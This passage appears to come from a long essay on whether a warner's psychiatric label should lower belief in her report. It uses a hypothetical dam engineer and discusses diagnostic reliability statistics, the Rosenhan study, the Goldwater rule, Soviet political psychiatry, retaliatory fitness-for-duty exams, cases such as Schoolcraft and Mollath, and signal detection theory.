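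The Watergate wrongdoing was real. Nixon resigned in 1974, and John Mitchell went to prison for his part in the cover-up. In 1975 McCord said that Martha Mitchell's account of being held was basically true. His support is some evidence, but he was on the other side of the country at the time and presumably relied on what others told him. Several of her other allegations remain unproven, and being right about Watergate doesn't make them true. The term "Martha Mitchell effect" fits her own case loosely, since the people who dismissed her were mostly political aides and journalists rather than clinicians.

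A forensic psychiatrist has described a clearer case. A man who had come to the country as a refugee in the 1970s was in jail on minor nuisance charges. He told the jail's clinicians that he made his living by playing chess in a public park and that a documentary had been made about him. They recorded him as extremely delusional and grandiose and diagnosed a psychotic disorder, although he had no other sign of psychosis. He suggested ways to confirm his story, but they didn't try them. A brief web search would have confirmed it. He spent two months in jail, and his records described him as refusing treatment for an illness he did not have.

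The same psychiatrist once worked at a Maryland state hospital that admitted a poor, severely psychotic man who said he had played bass with famous jazz musicians in the 1960s. The staff thought this was a delusion of grandeur until a social worker established that it was true. They had wrongly taken his psychosis as a reason to disbelieve his life story.

Neither man was warning of anything. The psychiatrist chose both cases because the stories proved true, so the cases can't show how often clinicians make this mistake, but they do show how little effort the missing check can take.

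### How often clinicians agree

Before the DSM-5 came out, researchers tested whether two clinicians who saw the same patient would reach the same diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports the results from 11 academic centres. Two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing about any earlier diagnosis.

Two clinicians will sometimes agree by luck. The researchers allowed for this with a statistic called *kappa*:

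kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two clinicians each diagnose schizophrenia in 20 of the same 100 patients. If they chose at random, they would both say yes to about 4 patients and both say no to about 64, so they would agree on about 68. In the trials the kappa for schizophrenia was 0.46, which in this example means they would agree on about 83 patients. They would mostly agree about who doesn't have schizophrenia. Of the 20 patients one clinician diagnoses with it, the other would diagnose only about 11.

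The last column below makes the same calculation for four adult diagnoses, again supposing that each clinician gives the diagnosis to 20% of patients.

| | Kappa, all sites together | Kappa at individual sites | Chance that a second clinician confirms the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Post-traumatic stress disorder** | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 | 74% |
| **Bipolar I disorder** | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 65% |
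| **Schizophrenia** | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 | 57% |
| **Major depression** | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 | 42% |

The researchers called the figure for schizophrenia "good" and the one for depression "questionable". Some of the disagreement had causes other than error. David Kupfer, who chaired the group that revised the manual, told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so a patient may have changed between the two interviews. Many patients also had several disorders at once, and one clinician might list them all while another decided that a single diagnosis covered everything.

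The trials give no figure for delusional disorder, so they don't directly measure how well clinicians agree that somebody is deluded. Two clinicians can also agree and both be wrong. But for some common diagnoses, a second clinician would often have disagreed with the first, even though both had training and a patient in front of them, and the dam's operator has neither.

### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

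For decades the best-known evidence of psychiatric error was "On being sane in insane places", which the Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan published in *Science* in 1973. He reported that eight healthy people had gone to 12 hospitals and complained of a voice saying "hollow", "empty" and "thud", but had otherwise behaved normally. Every hospital admitted them, nearly always with a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and staff then read their ordinary behaviour as symptoms.

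The journalist Susannah Cahalan investigated the study for her book *The Great Pretender* (2019). Aftab writes in *50 Shades of Misdiagnosis* that her research began as a celebration of the study. She also had a personal reason to sympathise with it, because doctors had once mistaken her autoimmune brain disease for a psychiatric illness. Her criticism therefore went against her initial view.

Rosenhan was the first of his own pseudopatients. According to the hospital records Cahalan obtained, he had reported suicidal thoughts and great distress about the voices, and had put a copper pot over his head to keep them out. A psychiatrist who heard all that had good reason to admit him. Cahalan could identify only two other pseudopatients. One of them, Harry Lando, had found his stay calming and helpful, and Rosenhan left him out of the published study. Buchanan reports in *Book Review* that Cahalan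 found the study's figures did not change when Rosenhan removed Lando's data. Cahalan also found no evidence for the study's famous sequel, in which a hospital supposedly identified more than 40 impostors among its patients when Rosenhan had sent none.

In *How a fraudulent experiment set psychiatry back decades*, the sociologist Andrew Scull (2020) calls the study one of the greatest scientific frauds of recent history. Buchanan is more cautious about the missing pseudopatients, because it is hard to prove that somebody never existed. But he thinks that if they did exist, their experiences would not match Rosenhan's account well. The known misstatements are bad enough that nobody should cite the study to show that psychiatrists can't tell the sane from the insane.

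Rosenhan was also giving a warning, about psychiatric diagnosis, and his conduct doesn't show that diagnosis is reliable. Buchanan compares him to a lawyer framing a guilty man. The DSM-5 field trials are much better evidence of unreliable diagnosis, and they don't depend on Rosenhan's honesty.

### The Goldwater rule

In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA remains committed to supporting Goldwater Rule* records that 1,189 of the 2,417 who replied said he was not. They had not examined him, and he later won a defamation suit against the magazine.

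The American Psychiatric Association adopted the *Goldwater rule* in 1973. As Kels quotes it in *Goldwater redux*, the rule allows psychiatrists to discuss psychiatric issues in general but forbids them to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have proper authorisation. In 2017 the association's ethics committee explained that this covers every professional opinion, including that someone has no disorder. A psychiatrist who supports a warner therefore can't vouch for the warner's sanity from a distance either.

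Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever* defends the rule mainly on ethical grounds. Public diagnoses could make patients doubt that psychiatrists will keep their secrets, and they can strip the people diagnosed of dignity. Psychiatrists would also take opposite sides in political disputes and discredit their profession. A psychiatrist who testifies in court about somebody she could not examine must say that her opinion is limited. She is still expected to study the documents and interview people who know the facts, which television commentators seldom do.

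The rule also rests on the claim that a sound opinion requires an interview. Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017), in *The Goldwater Rule*, doubt this. They argue that unstructured interviews have questionable validity, partly because people can present themselves in a good light, and that a person's life record and the accounts of those who know them well can be informative. Lilienfeld (2017), in *The role of psychiatrists in the age of Trump*, calls the empirical support for requiring an interview negligible.

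Research on personality gives their argument some support. Observers' ratings of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy correlate with people's self-ratings at a little under 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Observers evidently detect these traits to some degree, although this research concerns lasting traits rather than delusions.

The psychologist Nick Davis accepts much of this but still wants to keep the rule. In *Questioning the Goldwater Rule* (2018), he mentions that James Parkinson saw one of the six cases in his original description of Parkinson's disease only from across the street. But Davis thinks everyone is entitled to privacy about their health, and he points out that a label can stigmatise people even when nothing shows that the disorder makes them unfit for their job. Lilienfeld himself says in Emory University's *Goldwater Rule 'gagging' psychiatrists no longer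 relevant, analysis finds* (2017) that being able to diagnose someone at a distance doesn't mean a professional should.

Lilienfeld and his colleagues have the stronger case on the narrow question of evidence, but it gives little help to someone who wants to dismiss a warner. They have in mind a thorough investigation of somebody with substantial power over others, who has usually left years of speeches and interviews. Few warners have left such a record, and the people most eager to describe a warner's behaviour may have a stake in the conclusion, as the dam's operator does. Voters also have to judge a candidate's state of mind because they are deciding whether to trust that person with power, whereas the engineer's state of mind matters to the council only as a clue to whether the dam's foundation is sound.

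### Looking honest

Councillors who give up on diagnosing the engineer may still feel they can tell whether she is lying. Fricker described the experiments on this as generally pessimistic. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 research documents and 24,483 judges. People with no special training or aids were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

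People in these experiments therefore judged 47% of lies and 39% of true statements to be lies, so the impression that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If the council thought there was a 10% chance that the engineer was lying, that impression should raise its estimate to about 12%.

Bond and DePaulo also found that speakers looked more deceptive when they were motivated to be believed. An honest engineer who fears that a town will flood has a strong motive to be believed, so her listeners may mistake her urgency for dishonesty. Many of the lies in the experiments were trivial and told by strangers, and people may be somewhat better at judging the honesty of someone they know. But even a perfect lie detector would not reveal a delusion, because a deluded person believes what she says.

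### What a listener can observe

The councillors can watch how the engineer handles evidence without diagnosing her. They could start by asking what would change her mind. She might say that a leak through the foundation should grow as the reservoir rises, and that she will withdraw the warning if her lowest gauge stays flat through the next two wet weeks. Her warning would then depend on evidence the council can check. She might say instead that a rising gauge would prove the fault and a flat one would prove that the operator had tampered with it. Then she would go on warning whatever the gauge read, and the council could learn nothing about the reading from her continued worry. The operator might really have tampered with the gauge, so the council should have someone else read it.

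The councillors can also learn from how she treats her own mistakes. Anyone who takes hundreds of readings will get some of them wrong. If she tells the council that she misread a gauge, even though the correction weakens her case, the councillors have some reason to think that she checks her other figures and would report problems with those too. If she quietly drops the bad figure and raises a new alarm in its place, they should ask whether she has hidden other errors.

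They should also notice how specific she is. An inspector could disprove "cloudy water is coming out at the third joint from the east bank" in an afternoon, but "something is badly wrong up there" fits almost anything the inspector might find. A vague first report is not a bad sign, since people often notice that something is wrong before they know what. It is more worrying if she hears that the third joint is dry and says the leak is at the fifth, then hears that the fifth is dry too and accuses the inspectors of hiding the leak.

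The council should ask the operator the same questions. If he can't name any reading that would persuade him to lower the water, his confidence is no better evidence about the dam than the engineer's would be if she answered that way.

These signs come from reasoning about evidence rather than from trials with real warners, and they can mislead. A practised fraud can concede small points gracefully, while an exhausted engineer facing a hostile audience may refuse to concede anything. The chess player offered his clinicians ways to check his story, but this didn't help him because nobody used them. If the engineer names a test, the council should write down the gauge, the reading and the date, and send somebody to look.

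## Psychiatric labels used against people who reported wrongdoing

The clinicians who disbelieved the chess player had nothing to gain from his diagnosis. In other cases, the person accused of wrongdoing is the first to suggest that the accuser is ill. If the dam's operator also employed the engineer, he could send her to a doctor, and the council might hear nothing more about the foundation until the doctor had finished evaluating her.

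A doctor has to decide whether the engineer is well, and usually cannot inspect the dam. If he finds that she is ill, everyone else can explain her report without assuming it is true. Her later behaviour can then seem to confirm the diagnosis. If she protests, people may call her agitated, and if she correctly suspects the operator of arranging the examination, they may call her paranoid.

### Testimonial injustice

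In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, whose work on trust came up earlier) named a wrong that hearers do to speakers, *testimonial injustice*. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* quotes her as saying that the speaker "receives a credibility deficit owing to identity prejudice in the hearer". A speaker suffers a *credibility deficit* when the hearer believes them less than their evidence deserves. Her example is a White police officer who stops a Black driver, asks whether the car is his, and out of racial prejudice doesn't believe the true answer.

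Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, argue that psychiatric patients are especially vulnerable to being disbelieved because of prejudice. They say stereotypes are often useful generalisations, but a prejudiced hearer holds on to one despite evidence against it. They also say that people familiar with psychiatric services learn to hide psychotic symptoms, because admitting to them can lead to detention. A psychiatrist may therefore judge a patient who admits to such symptoms to be more severely ill, on the assumption that the patient couldn't hide them.

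One of their cases concerns a former nun in her early fifties. Someone working on her house raised the alarm, and the police found smoke damage but no fire damage. She said she had burned incense for years to drive away evil spirits. A hospital detained her, and a psychiatrist and a nurse claimed that she was psychotic. A tribunal reviewed her week on the ward, found no sign of psychosis or fire-setting, decided her beliefs fitted her religion, and ended the detention.

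Prejudice in Miranda Fricker's sense doesn't fully describe an employer who retaliates. If a manager knows that an employee's report is true and orders a psychiatric examination anyway, he is relying on other people's prejudice to make them disbelieve it.

### Experiments that change only the label

Temerlin (1968), in *Suggestion Effects in Psychiatric Diagnosis*, played psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and graduate students a recorded interview in which an actor portrayed a healthy, contented man. Beforehand, a respected figure in the field remarked that the man seemed neurotic but was actually psychotic. Fifteen of 25 psychiatrists, 7 of 25 clinical psychologists and 5 of 45 graduate students then diagnosed a psychosis. None of the listeners in the comparison groups, who heard the same recording without the remark, did so.

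An expert colleague's opinion is evidence, so it was reasonable for the listeners to shift somewhat towards it. But they had also heard the interview, which should have made the remark matter much less.

Langer and Abelson (1974), in *A Patient by Any Other Name*, showed therapists a video of a man talking about his work, telling some that he was a job applicant and others that he was a patient. Traditional, psychoanalytically minded therapists thought him considerably more disturbed when told he was a patient. Behaviour therapists, whose training had taught them to be wary of labels, thought him fairly well adjusted in both cases.

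These two small studies support the claim that a psychiatric label makes a speaker seem more ill, but they didn't test whether listeners would be less likely to believe him if he reported a crime. That effect is plausible, since people in the experiments on personal attacks readily discounted scientists accused of misconduct, but it needs to be tested separately.

### When less belief is justified

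Delusions sometimes produce false reports, so a listener who learns of a person's diagnosis may be right to give their report less credence. *Antipsychotic Discontinuation through the Lens of Epistemic Injustice* accepts that delusions can make some people's information untrustworthy, and uses the word "injustice" only when the loss of credibility is unjustified. Crichton and colleagues likewise say that a known liar deserves less credibility, but they object to inferring from one delusional belief that none of the patient's beliefs is credible.

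How much a diagnosis should lower belief in a warning therefore depends on the particular claim. Suppose a psychiatrist whom the council trusts finds that the engineer has a delusion about her husband's fidelity. To allow for some effect on her work, the council might assume that she would raise false alarms at 15 of 100 sound dams instead of 10. Her warning would then raise the probability of a fault from 2% to about 10%, compared with 14% before the diagnosis. A councillor who disregards everything she says goes back to 2%, which is justified only if the delusion has made her no more likely to warn about a faulty dam than a sound one.

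If she had a delusion that the operator was persecuting her, the council should give little weight to her claim that he tampered with a gauge. It would have less reason to doubt her reading of a gauge he never touched, and almost no reason to doubt a reading that another engineer had repeated.

### "Sluggish schizophrenia" in the Soviet Union

Soviet psychiatrists had a diagnosis they could apply to almost any critic of the state. Andrei Snezhnevsky, who led the Moscow school, described a "sluggish" schizophrenia that progressed little and lacked the usual psychotic symptoms. According to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, doctors often had only indirect signs and minor personality changes as evidence. While Western psychiatrists were narrowing the diagnosis of schizophrenia, Snezhnevsky's broad version allowed Soviet doctors to declare critics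 legally incompetent.

The idea had respectable scientific origins, which *Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …* (Schacht, 2023) traces to the international networks of experts of the early twentieth century. Its meaning shifted once Soviet psychiatry was cut off from those networks. But a diagnosis that requires so few signs can't separate sick dissidents from healthy ones. If doctors would give it to nearly all dissidents, sick or healthy, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it provides almost no evidence of whether a dissident was ill.

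The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya helped to found and edit *A Chronicle of Current Events*, an underground bulletin that recorded political arrests, trials and confinements. Police arrested her in December 1969. Investigators sent her to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, where a commission diagnosed sluggish schizophrenia, and a court committed her to a psychiatric hospital. The authorities released her in 1972. After she emigrated, French psychiatrists examined her at her request and found her mentally normal. The Moscow commission did not assess the accuracy of the bulletin, which printed names and dates that anyone with access to the files could have checked, and which published corrections of its mistakes.

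van Voren (2021), in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia*, calls this the main diagnosis used against Soviet dissidents and holds the leading psychiatrists responsible for the forced hospitalisation of thousands. He has campaigned against such abuse for almost 45 years, but the charge doesn't depend on him alone. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* describes how the World Psychiatric Association argued over the abuse from 1971 to 1989. The Soviet Union withdrew from the association in 1983 and came back six years later under conditions. Researchers have also collected extensive reports of systematic abuse in Romania in the 1980s, while the cases reported in Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria were isolated.

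Soviet officials often knew that the dissidents' reports were true, so checking the reports would not have saved the dissidents. Diagnosing them as mentally ill discredited them with people elsewhere who might have believed them, and it let the state avoid a trial at which they could argue back.

### Fitness-for-duty examinations in the United States

A fitness-for-duty examination is a medical assessment that an employer orders to find out whether someone can do a job safely. In the 1970s, American federal agencies could use one to push an employee into disability retirement. Employees who refused the examination could lose their jobs. *Pryor* (Court of Claims, 1977) concerned a Defense Department employee who was dismissed for insubordination in 1973 because she refused a psychiatric evaluation.

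Donald Soeken, a social worker, carried out such assessments for the Public Health Service. *Donald Ray Soeken* (Turner, 2021), published on a website that campaigns for whistleblowers, tells his story. Soeken came to think that most of the people sent to him were not mentally ill but had clashed with their bosses, often after reporting something. One was a secretary at the Department of Transportation who had reported that colleagues were padding their overtime. The department made her take an examination, a doctor diagnosed her with paranoid schizophrenia, and she left with a disability pension of $300 a month. Soeken read her personnel files and concluded that she had no mental disorder.

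This is Soeken's own recollection, and he was judging the secretary's sanity from a file, which is the kind of shortcut he objected to. Turner doesn't mention anyone looking into the overtime, which an auditor could have checked against the timesheets without judging her sanity.

Soeken testified to a congressional subcommittee in 1978. Its report, which McPhie (2014), in *Whistleblowers must watch for retaliatory fitness-for-duty exams*, quotes, found that agencies were using the examinations for retaliation and because of personality conflicts. The government then changed the rules in stages:

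- In 1984 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, stopped agencies from ordering medical examinations except in limited situations, such as for jobs with medical standards. Otherwise an agency could only offer one.
- The Office of Personnel Management (2010) allowed a compulsory psychiatric examination only if a properly ordered general examination had found no physical explanation for worrying behaviour, or if the job's medical standards called for one.
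- In 1994, as *Caddell v. Department of Justice* records, Congress added the decision to order psychiatric testing to the list of "personnel actions" in the law that protects whistleblowers, so an agency may not order it as a reprisal.
- More recently, VanDercar and Bruce (2021), in *Fitness for Duty Evaluations Predicated on Psychological Data*, discussed a federal appeals court's recognition that employees have a right to see and challenge the psychological assessments behind an adverse finding.

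These rules make it harder to respond to a report by questioning the reporter's health, but none of them requires anyone to investigate the report.

The practice did not disappear. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* gives survey results from federal employees who believed they had suffered or been threatened with reprisal for reporting something. Among them, 1.6% in 1992 and 6.1% in 2010 said their agency had required a fitness-for-duty examination. McPhie, a former chairman of the board, calls this a small but growing problem. It is small, since 6.1% of roughly 400 people is about 24, but the growth is less certain. The rise is smaller than the board's five-point margin of error for a group of that size, and the survey recorded what employees believed, not established facts.

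*John Doe v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (2012), a decision of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, shows how hard a single case can be to judge. In February 2009 Doe, a woman despite the pseudonym, wrote to her agency's deputy inspector general that people had broken into her home several times since she had given information to one of the deputy's former colleagues. She later accused one supervisor of giving a transit officer the number of her train car, and others of listening to her conversations. A new supervisor ordered an examination in May. The agency's psychologist diagnosed a psychotic delusional disorder and declared her unfit for work. In August her own doctor wrote that she was no danger to anyone and could return to work without restriction. The agency's psychologist found this report insufficient, and the dispute continued until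 the agency stopped her pay in November.

The board ruled that the agency had never had the authority to order the first examination, because her job had no medical standards, and it reversed her enforced leave on that ground. It upheld the dismissal of her retaliation claims but sent her disability discrimination claims back for further hearing. The ruling did not establish that the break-ins had happened or that the psychologist was wrong.

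### Adrian Schoolcraft

Adrian Schoolcraft, a police officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, began secretly recording his superiors in 2008. He accused them of setting quotas for stops and summonses, and of discouraging or downgrading reports of crime to make the statistics look better. In April 2009 a police psychologist took away his gun and put him on desk duty. On 7 October he gave his evidence to the department's investigators.

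On 31 October he went home about an hour early, saying he felt ill. That evening a group of senior officers entered his apartment. When he refused to go with them, a deputy chief had him taken in handcuffs to Jamaica Hospital as an emotionally disturbed person. The police took a recorder they found on him, but a second one kept running. Doctors held him on a psychiatric ward for six days. They wrote that his thinking was clear and his memory intact, but also that he was paranoid about his supervisors.

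In June 2010 the department's investigators completed a report that substantiated most of his allegations and found a concerted effort in the precinct to underreport crime. The department kept the report to itself until the *Village Voice* newspaper revealed it in 2012. New York City settled his lawsuit in 2015 for $600,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

The department therefore investigated his report properly. But his doctors relied on what officers told them about him, although he was accusing the police and investigators in the same department were already examining his evidence. If the doctors had called those investigators, they would have learned that his complaint about his supervisors was under serious inquiry, though this couldn't have settled whether he was ill.

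### Gustl Mollath

In 2002, while his marriage was breaking up, Gustl Mollath, who restored vintage cars in Nuremberg, wrote to the HypoVereinsbank accusing his wife and some of her colleagues there of moving clients' untaxed money to Switzerland. The bank's internal auditors reported in March 2003 that every allegation they could check was true. The bank dismissed his wife but did not publish the report or send it to the prosecutors.

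Mollath's wife, meanwhile, accused him of assaulting her and holding her against her will. In September 2003 she gave the court a letter from a doctor who had never met him but thought, from her description, that he was probably seriously ill. The court ordered a psychiatric assessment. Mollath sent prosecutors a complaint about the transfers, with names and account details, but they declined to investigate because they found it too vague. In early 2004 a judge who later presided at his trial phoned the tax office, where an official noted that Mollath was apparently not in his right mind. The tax investigators dropped the matter.

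Mollath refused to be examined. A psychiatrist observed him in hospital for five weeks and diagnosed a paranoid system of beliefs centred on the illegal money. In August 2006 the court found that he had carried out the assaults and slashed car tyres. It acquitted him because he might not have been responsible for his actions, and committed him to a secure hospital.

The judges wrote that money transfers of the kind he described might well have taken place, and that his delusion lay in linking almost everybody who opposed him, including a psychiatrist, to the scandal. This distinction between particular claims is reasonable, and a listener should draw it too. But the court drew it without finding out how much of the story was true. If most of it was, suspecting a cover-up was less of a leap than the judges supposed.

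The audit became public in late 2012 and caused an outcry. A higher court ordered a new trial and released Mollath in August 2013, after more than seven years. In 2014 the new court again found that he had assaulted his wife in 2001, but it considered the other charges unproven, acquitted him, and held that there had been no grounds to commit him. The audit had confirmed his claims about the bank, and whether he had been violent had no bearing on them.

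Mollath's case is the clearest example of the usual failure. The tax office had a complaint that its own staff were equipped to check, but it relied on an opinion about the complainant instead. The auditors had examined the records, and the bank had held their findings for more than three years when the court committed him.

### Whittaker Chambers and Alger Hiss

Defence lawyers can also apply a psychiatric label to an accuser. In 1948 Whittaker Chambers, a magazine editor and former courier for Soviet intelligence, said that Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, had been a secret communist. He later said that Hiss had also given him government documents. Hiss denied the accusations under oath. It was too late to charge him with espionage, so prosecutors tried him for perjury, and the first jury could not agree on a verdict.

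At the second trial the defence called a psychiatrist, Carl Binger, who had watched Chambers testify and read his writings but had not examined him. Binger told the jury that Chambers had a psychopathic personality, a condition whose symptoms included pathological lying. This was more than two decades before the Goldwater rule.

The prosecutor, Thomas Murphy, asked how common each sign was in people who were not psychopaths. Binger had noted that Chambers often looked at the ceiling while testifying, but Murphy's staff had counted Binger doing the same 59 times. When Binger mentioned Chambers's careless dress, Murphy named celebrated people who dressed badly. When Binger called it abnormal that Chambers had hidden microfilm in a hollow pumpkin, Murphy asked about other famous hiding places. In the terms used for the engineer, he was showing that the signs had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

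Binger did have better evidence that Chambers was unreliable, because Chambers had earlier lied under oath by denying that he knew of any espionage. That was a good reason not to convict Hiss on Chambers's word alone, but the jury also had documents. Chambers had produced notes in Hiss's handwriting and dozens of typed pages copied from State Department documents. Experts matched nearly all of the typing to letters from the Hiss family's typewriter. The jury convicted Hiss in January 1950.

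Later evidence has mostly supported Chambers. In the 1990s the American government released a Soviet cable from March 1945 that its codebreakers had deciphered. The cable was about an agent called "Ales", whom an official note identified as probably Hiss. A former KGB officer's notes on Soviet files became public in 2009, and they name Hiss as an agent. Most historians now think Hiss was guilty, though a minority dispute that he was Ales and maintain that he was innocent. These files don't show whether Chambers had the disordered personality Binger described, but he could have had it and still kept real documents.

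### Referrals that never become famous

Schoolcraft and Mollath are well known because somebody confirmed what they had said. Justified referrals of confused employees don't make the news, so famous cases can't show how often such referrals are justified. GAO's *Extent of Use and Application of Fitness-for-Duty Examinations by Federal Agencies* (1977) collected information on 2,518 requests for examinations made at 32 agencies and the Postal Service since July 1973. If, hypothetically, 50 of those had been reprisals against people whose reports were accurate, reformers would have had 50 scandals to describe, but these would have been only about 2% of the requests. Famous cases also leave out people whose true reports nobody checked.

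If a listener knows only that an accused manager ordered a psychiatric examination of his accuser, the value of that order as evidence depends on whether he refers truthful accusers more or less often than false ones. If he would refer 6 of every 100 employees who accused him truthfully and 6 of every 100 who accused him falsely, the referral is no evidence about the accusation. If he refers truthful accusers more often because true accusations frighten him more, it is slight evidence in the employee's favour. It counts against her only if he is more likely to refer people whose accusations are false, for example because he acts on signs of confusion that others noticed before she accused anyone.

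## Whether fear, obsession or illness makes warnings less accurate

Some people managers send for examination really are unwell. Suppose the council learns from a trusted source that the engineer is anxious, thinks about the dam all day and has been ill. It still has to work out how this affects her hit rate and false-alarm rate, and fear could easily raise both.

### Seeing better and speaking sooner

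Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate discrimination, which is how well a person can tell a real danger from a harmless situation, from the threshold, which is how much evidence she needs before she reports a danger. The two look alike to an observer. *Anxious to Detect Deceit* (Lozano, 2021) applies the theory to anxious people.

Suppose the engineer judges each foundation by how wet it looks. Faulty dams look wetter on average, but some sound ones are wetter than some faulty ones, so she picks a level of wetness and reports every dam above it. If wetness follows a bell curve of the same width at both kinds of dam, her discrimination is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

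d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. With the engineer's usual rates of 80% and 10%, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. If fear makes her report at a lower level of wetness, her hit rate might rise to 90%, but her false-alarm rate would then rise to 20%, and d′ would still be 2.12.

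| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Fault, if she warns | Fault, if she looks and doesn't warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual engineer** | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 14% | 0.5% |
| **Readier to report** | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | 8% | 0.3% |
| **Sees better** | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 27% | 0.2% |
| **Sees worse** | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 7% | 0.8% |

If 20 of 1,000 dams are faulty, the engineer who is readier to report would find two more real faults than usual and raise 98 more false alarms. Each of her warnings is therefore less likely to be correct, though a dam she doesn't report is more likely to be sound. The second and third engineers both catch 90% of the faults, so a study that counts only hits would show no difference between them.

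Obsession may also change how often she checks the dam. Suppose each visit to a sound dam has an independent 10% chance of misleading her. If she warns when even one visit looks bad, ten visits give her a 65% chance of a false alarm, and her warning raises the probability of a fault only from 2% to 3%. If she warns only when at least five of the ten visits look bad, her false-alarm rate drops to about 0.2% and her hit rate rises above 99%. Real visits are less independent than this, because she could misread the same harmless puddle every time. But the council should still ask about all her visits, as it should about all her gauges.

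### Anxious people as lookouts

The psychologist Tsachi Ein-Dor argues that groups benefit from having anxious members, who notice threats early and alert everyone else. His studies measure *attachment anxiety*, which is a personality trait rather than an illness. People with this trait tend to worry that those close to them will reject or abandon them.

In *Facing danger*, Ein-Dor (2014) reviews an experiment in which groups of three sat in a room that slowly filled with harmless smoke from what looked like a faulty computer. Groups noticed the smoke 11.5 seconds sooner for each extra point on a scale of attachment anxiety. The most anxious member also detected the smoke more often than chance would predict. But every group was exposed to real smoke, so the experiment couldn't show whether anxious people would also report smoke that wasn't there.

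Ein-Dor and Tal (2012), in *Scared saviors*, studied how people act once they know of a danger. Jarrett (2012) describes the experiment in *The advantage of having an anxiously attached person on your team*. Eighty undergraduates filled in questionnaires and returned two weeks later to rate paintings on a computer. After the third painting, a staged virus appeared to wipe the hard drive, and an actress playing the experimenter sent them for help. On the way they encountered someone with a survey, a request to do some photocopying, a sign asking them to wait and a student who had dropped a pile of papers. The more anxious students let these obstacles delay them less, even after the researchers allowed for extraversion, neuroticism and discomfort with closeness.

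This result is relevant to the 20 faulty dams in 100 that the engineer fails to report. At some of them she sees the signs but keeps quiet. Fear might make her speak up, which would raise her hit rate without making her misread damp more often. However, the students thought they had set off the virus themselves, so they may have acted faster partly out of guilt. The result needs repeating elsewhere, with a danger that the participants didn't cause.

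The claim that anxious people are better at spotting lies has been tested more. In *Full House of Fears*, Ein-Dor and Perry showed seven video clips to 202 people and ten to another 58. Participants who were more anxious recognised more of the lies but were no better at recognising true statements. If they also accused no more honest speakers, they were better at telling lies from truth. But each study had only four truthful clips, so a modest rise in false accusations would have been hard to detect.

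Ein-Dor, Perry-Paldi and colleagues (2017), in *It takes an insecure liar to catch a liar*, watched 68 people play a card game in which players lie about their cards and challenge each other. Each player's score was their correct challenges minus their wrong ones, and anxious players scored higher. But if cheating is common, players can raise this score just by challenging more often. If 70% of plays were dishonest, ten random challenges would score 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and twenty would score 8.

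Lozano measured separately how well people told lies from truths and how readily they called a statement a lie. She asked 254 adults to judge 20 one-minute videos, half of them lies. Anxious participants were no better at telling lies from truths, but they called more statements lies. People well above average in attachment anxiety wrongly judged 65% of honest speakers to be lying, compared with 59% for people well below average. However, the participants as a whole did no better than guessing, so the study is a poor test of whether anxiety affects the ability to detect lies.

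A Chinese study, *Impact of Adult Attachment Anxiety on Deception Judgments*, also failed to support Ein-Dor. According to Lozano, 173 students listened to ten travel stories, half of them invented. The anxious students were more inclined to believe the speaker when accuracy didn't affect their pay, and less accurate when it did. The studies' results conflict even on whether anxious people are more suspicious.

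The best evidence that anxious people can detect danger better comes from a shooting exercise in *Friend or foe* (2017), another of Ein-Dor's studies. Actors ran between obstacles carrying guns or other objects. PsyPost's *Study finds anxious people make accurate shooting decisions* reports that participants who were high in attachment anxiety and comfortable with closeness hit more of the armed people and shot at fewer of the unarmed ones. If they had only been more willing to shoot, they would have shot at more of both. But the exercise tested split-second reactions, whereas the engineer has had months to study her gauges.

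### Overestimating a danger

Cognitive theories of anxiety disorders hold that people who have them overestimate how likely a feared event is and how bad it would be. This could distort the engineer's risk estimate even if she read every gauge correctly. She might find real seepage and say that the dam has a one-in-ten chance of breaking when a calmer engineer would say one in a hundred. The council could then accept her readings and ask someone else to estimate the risk. It should also find out what she is anxious about, since a fear of flying, for example, may not affect how she judges a dam.

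### Jumping to conclusions

Researchers have long suspected that people with delusions make up their minds on too little evidence. *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* describes the usual test, in which one hidden jar holds 85 red beads and 15 blue ones, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter shows beads from one jar, one at a time, until the participant decides which jar it is.

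After one red bead, there is an 85% chance that the beads are coming from the mostly red jar. After two, the chance is 97%. Someone who always decides after one bead will therefore be wrong 15% of the time, whichever jar it is. Haste would also reduce an engineer's discrimination, in the signal detection sense. If she relied on her first gauge reading, she would report faults at some sound dams and pass some faulty ones.

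The same article summarises a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) in which people with psychosis asked for fewer beads than healthy people did. Among people with psychosis, those with delusions asked for fewer than those without. Other studies make the link look weaker:

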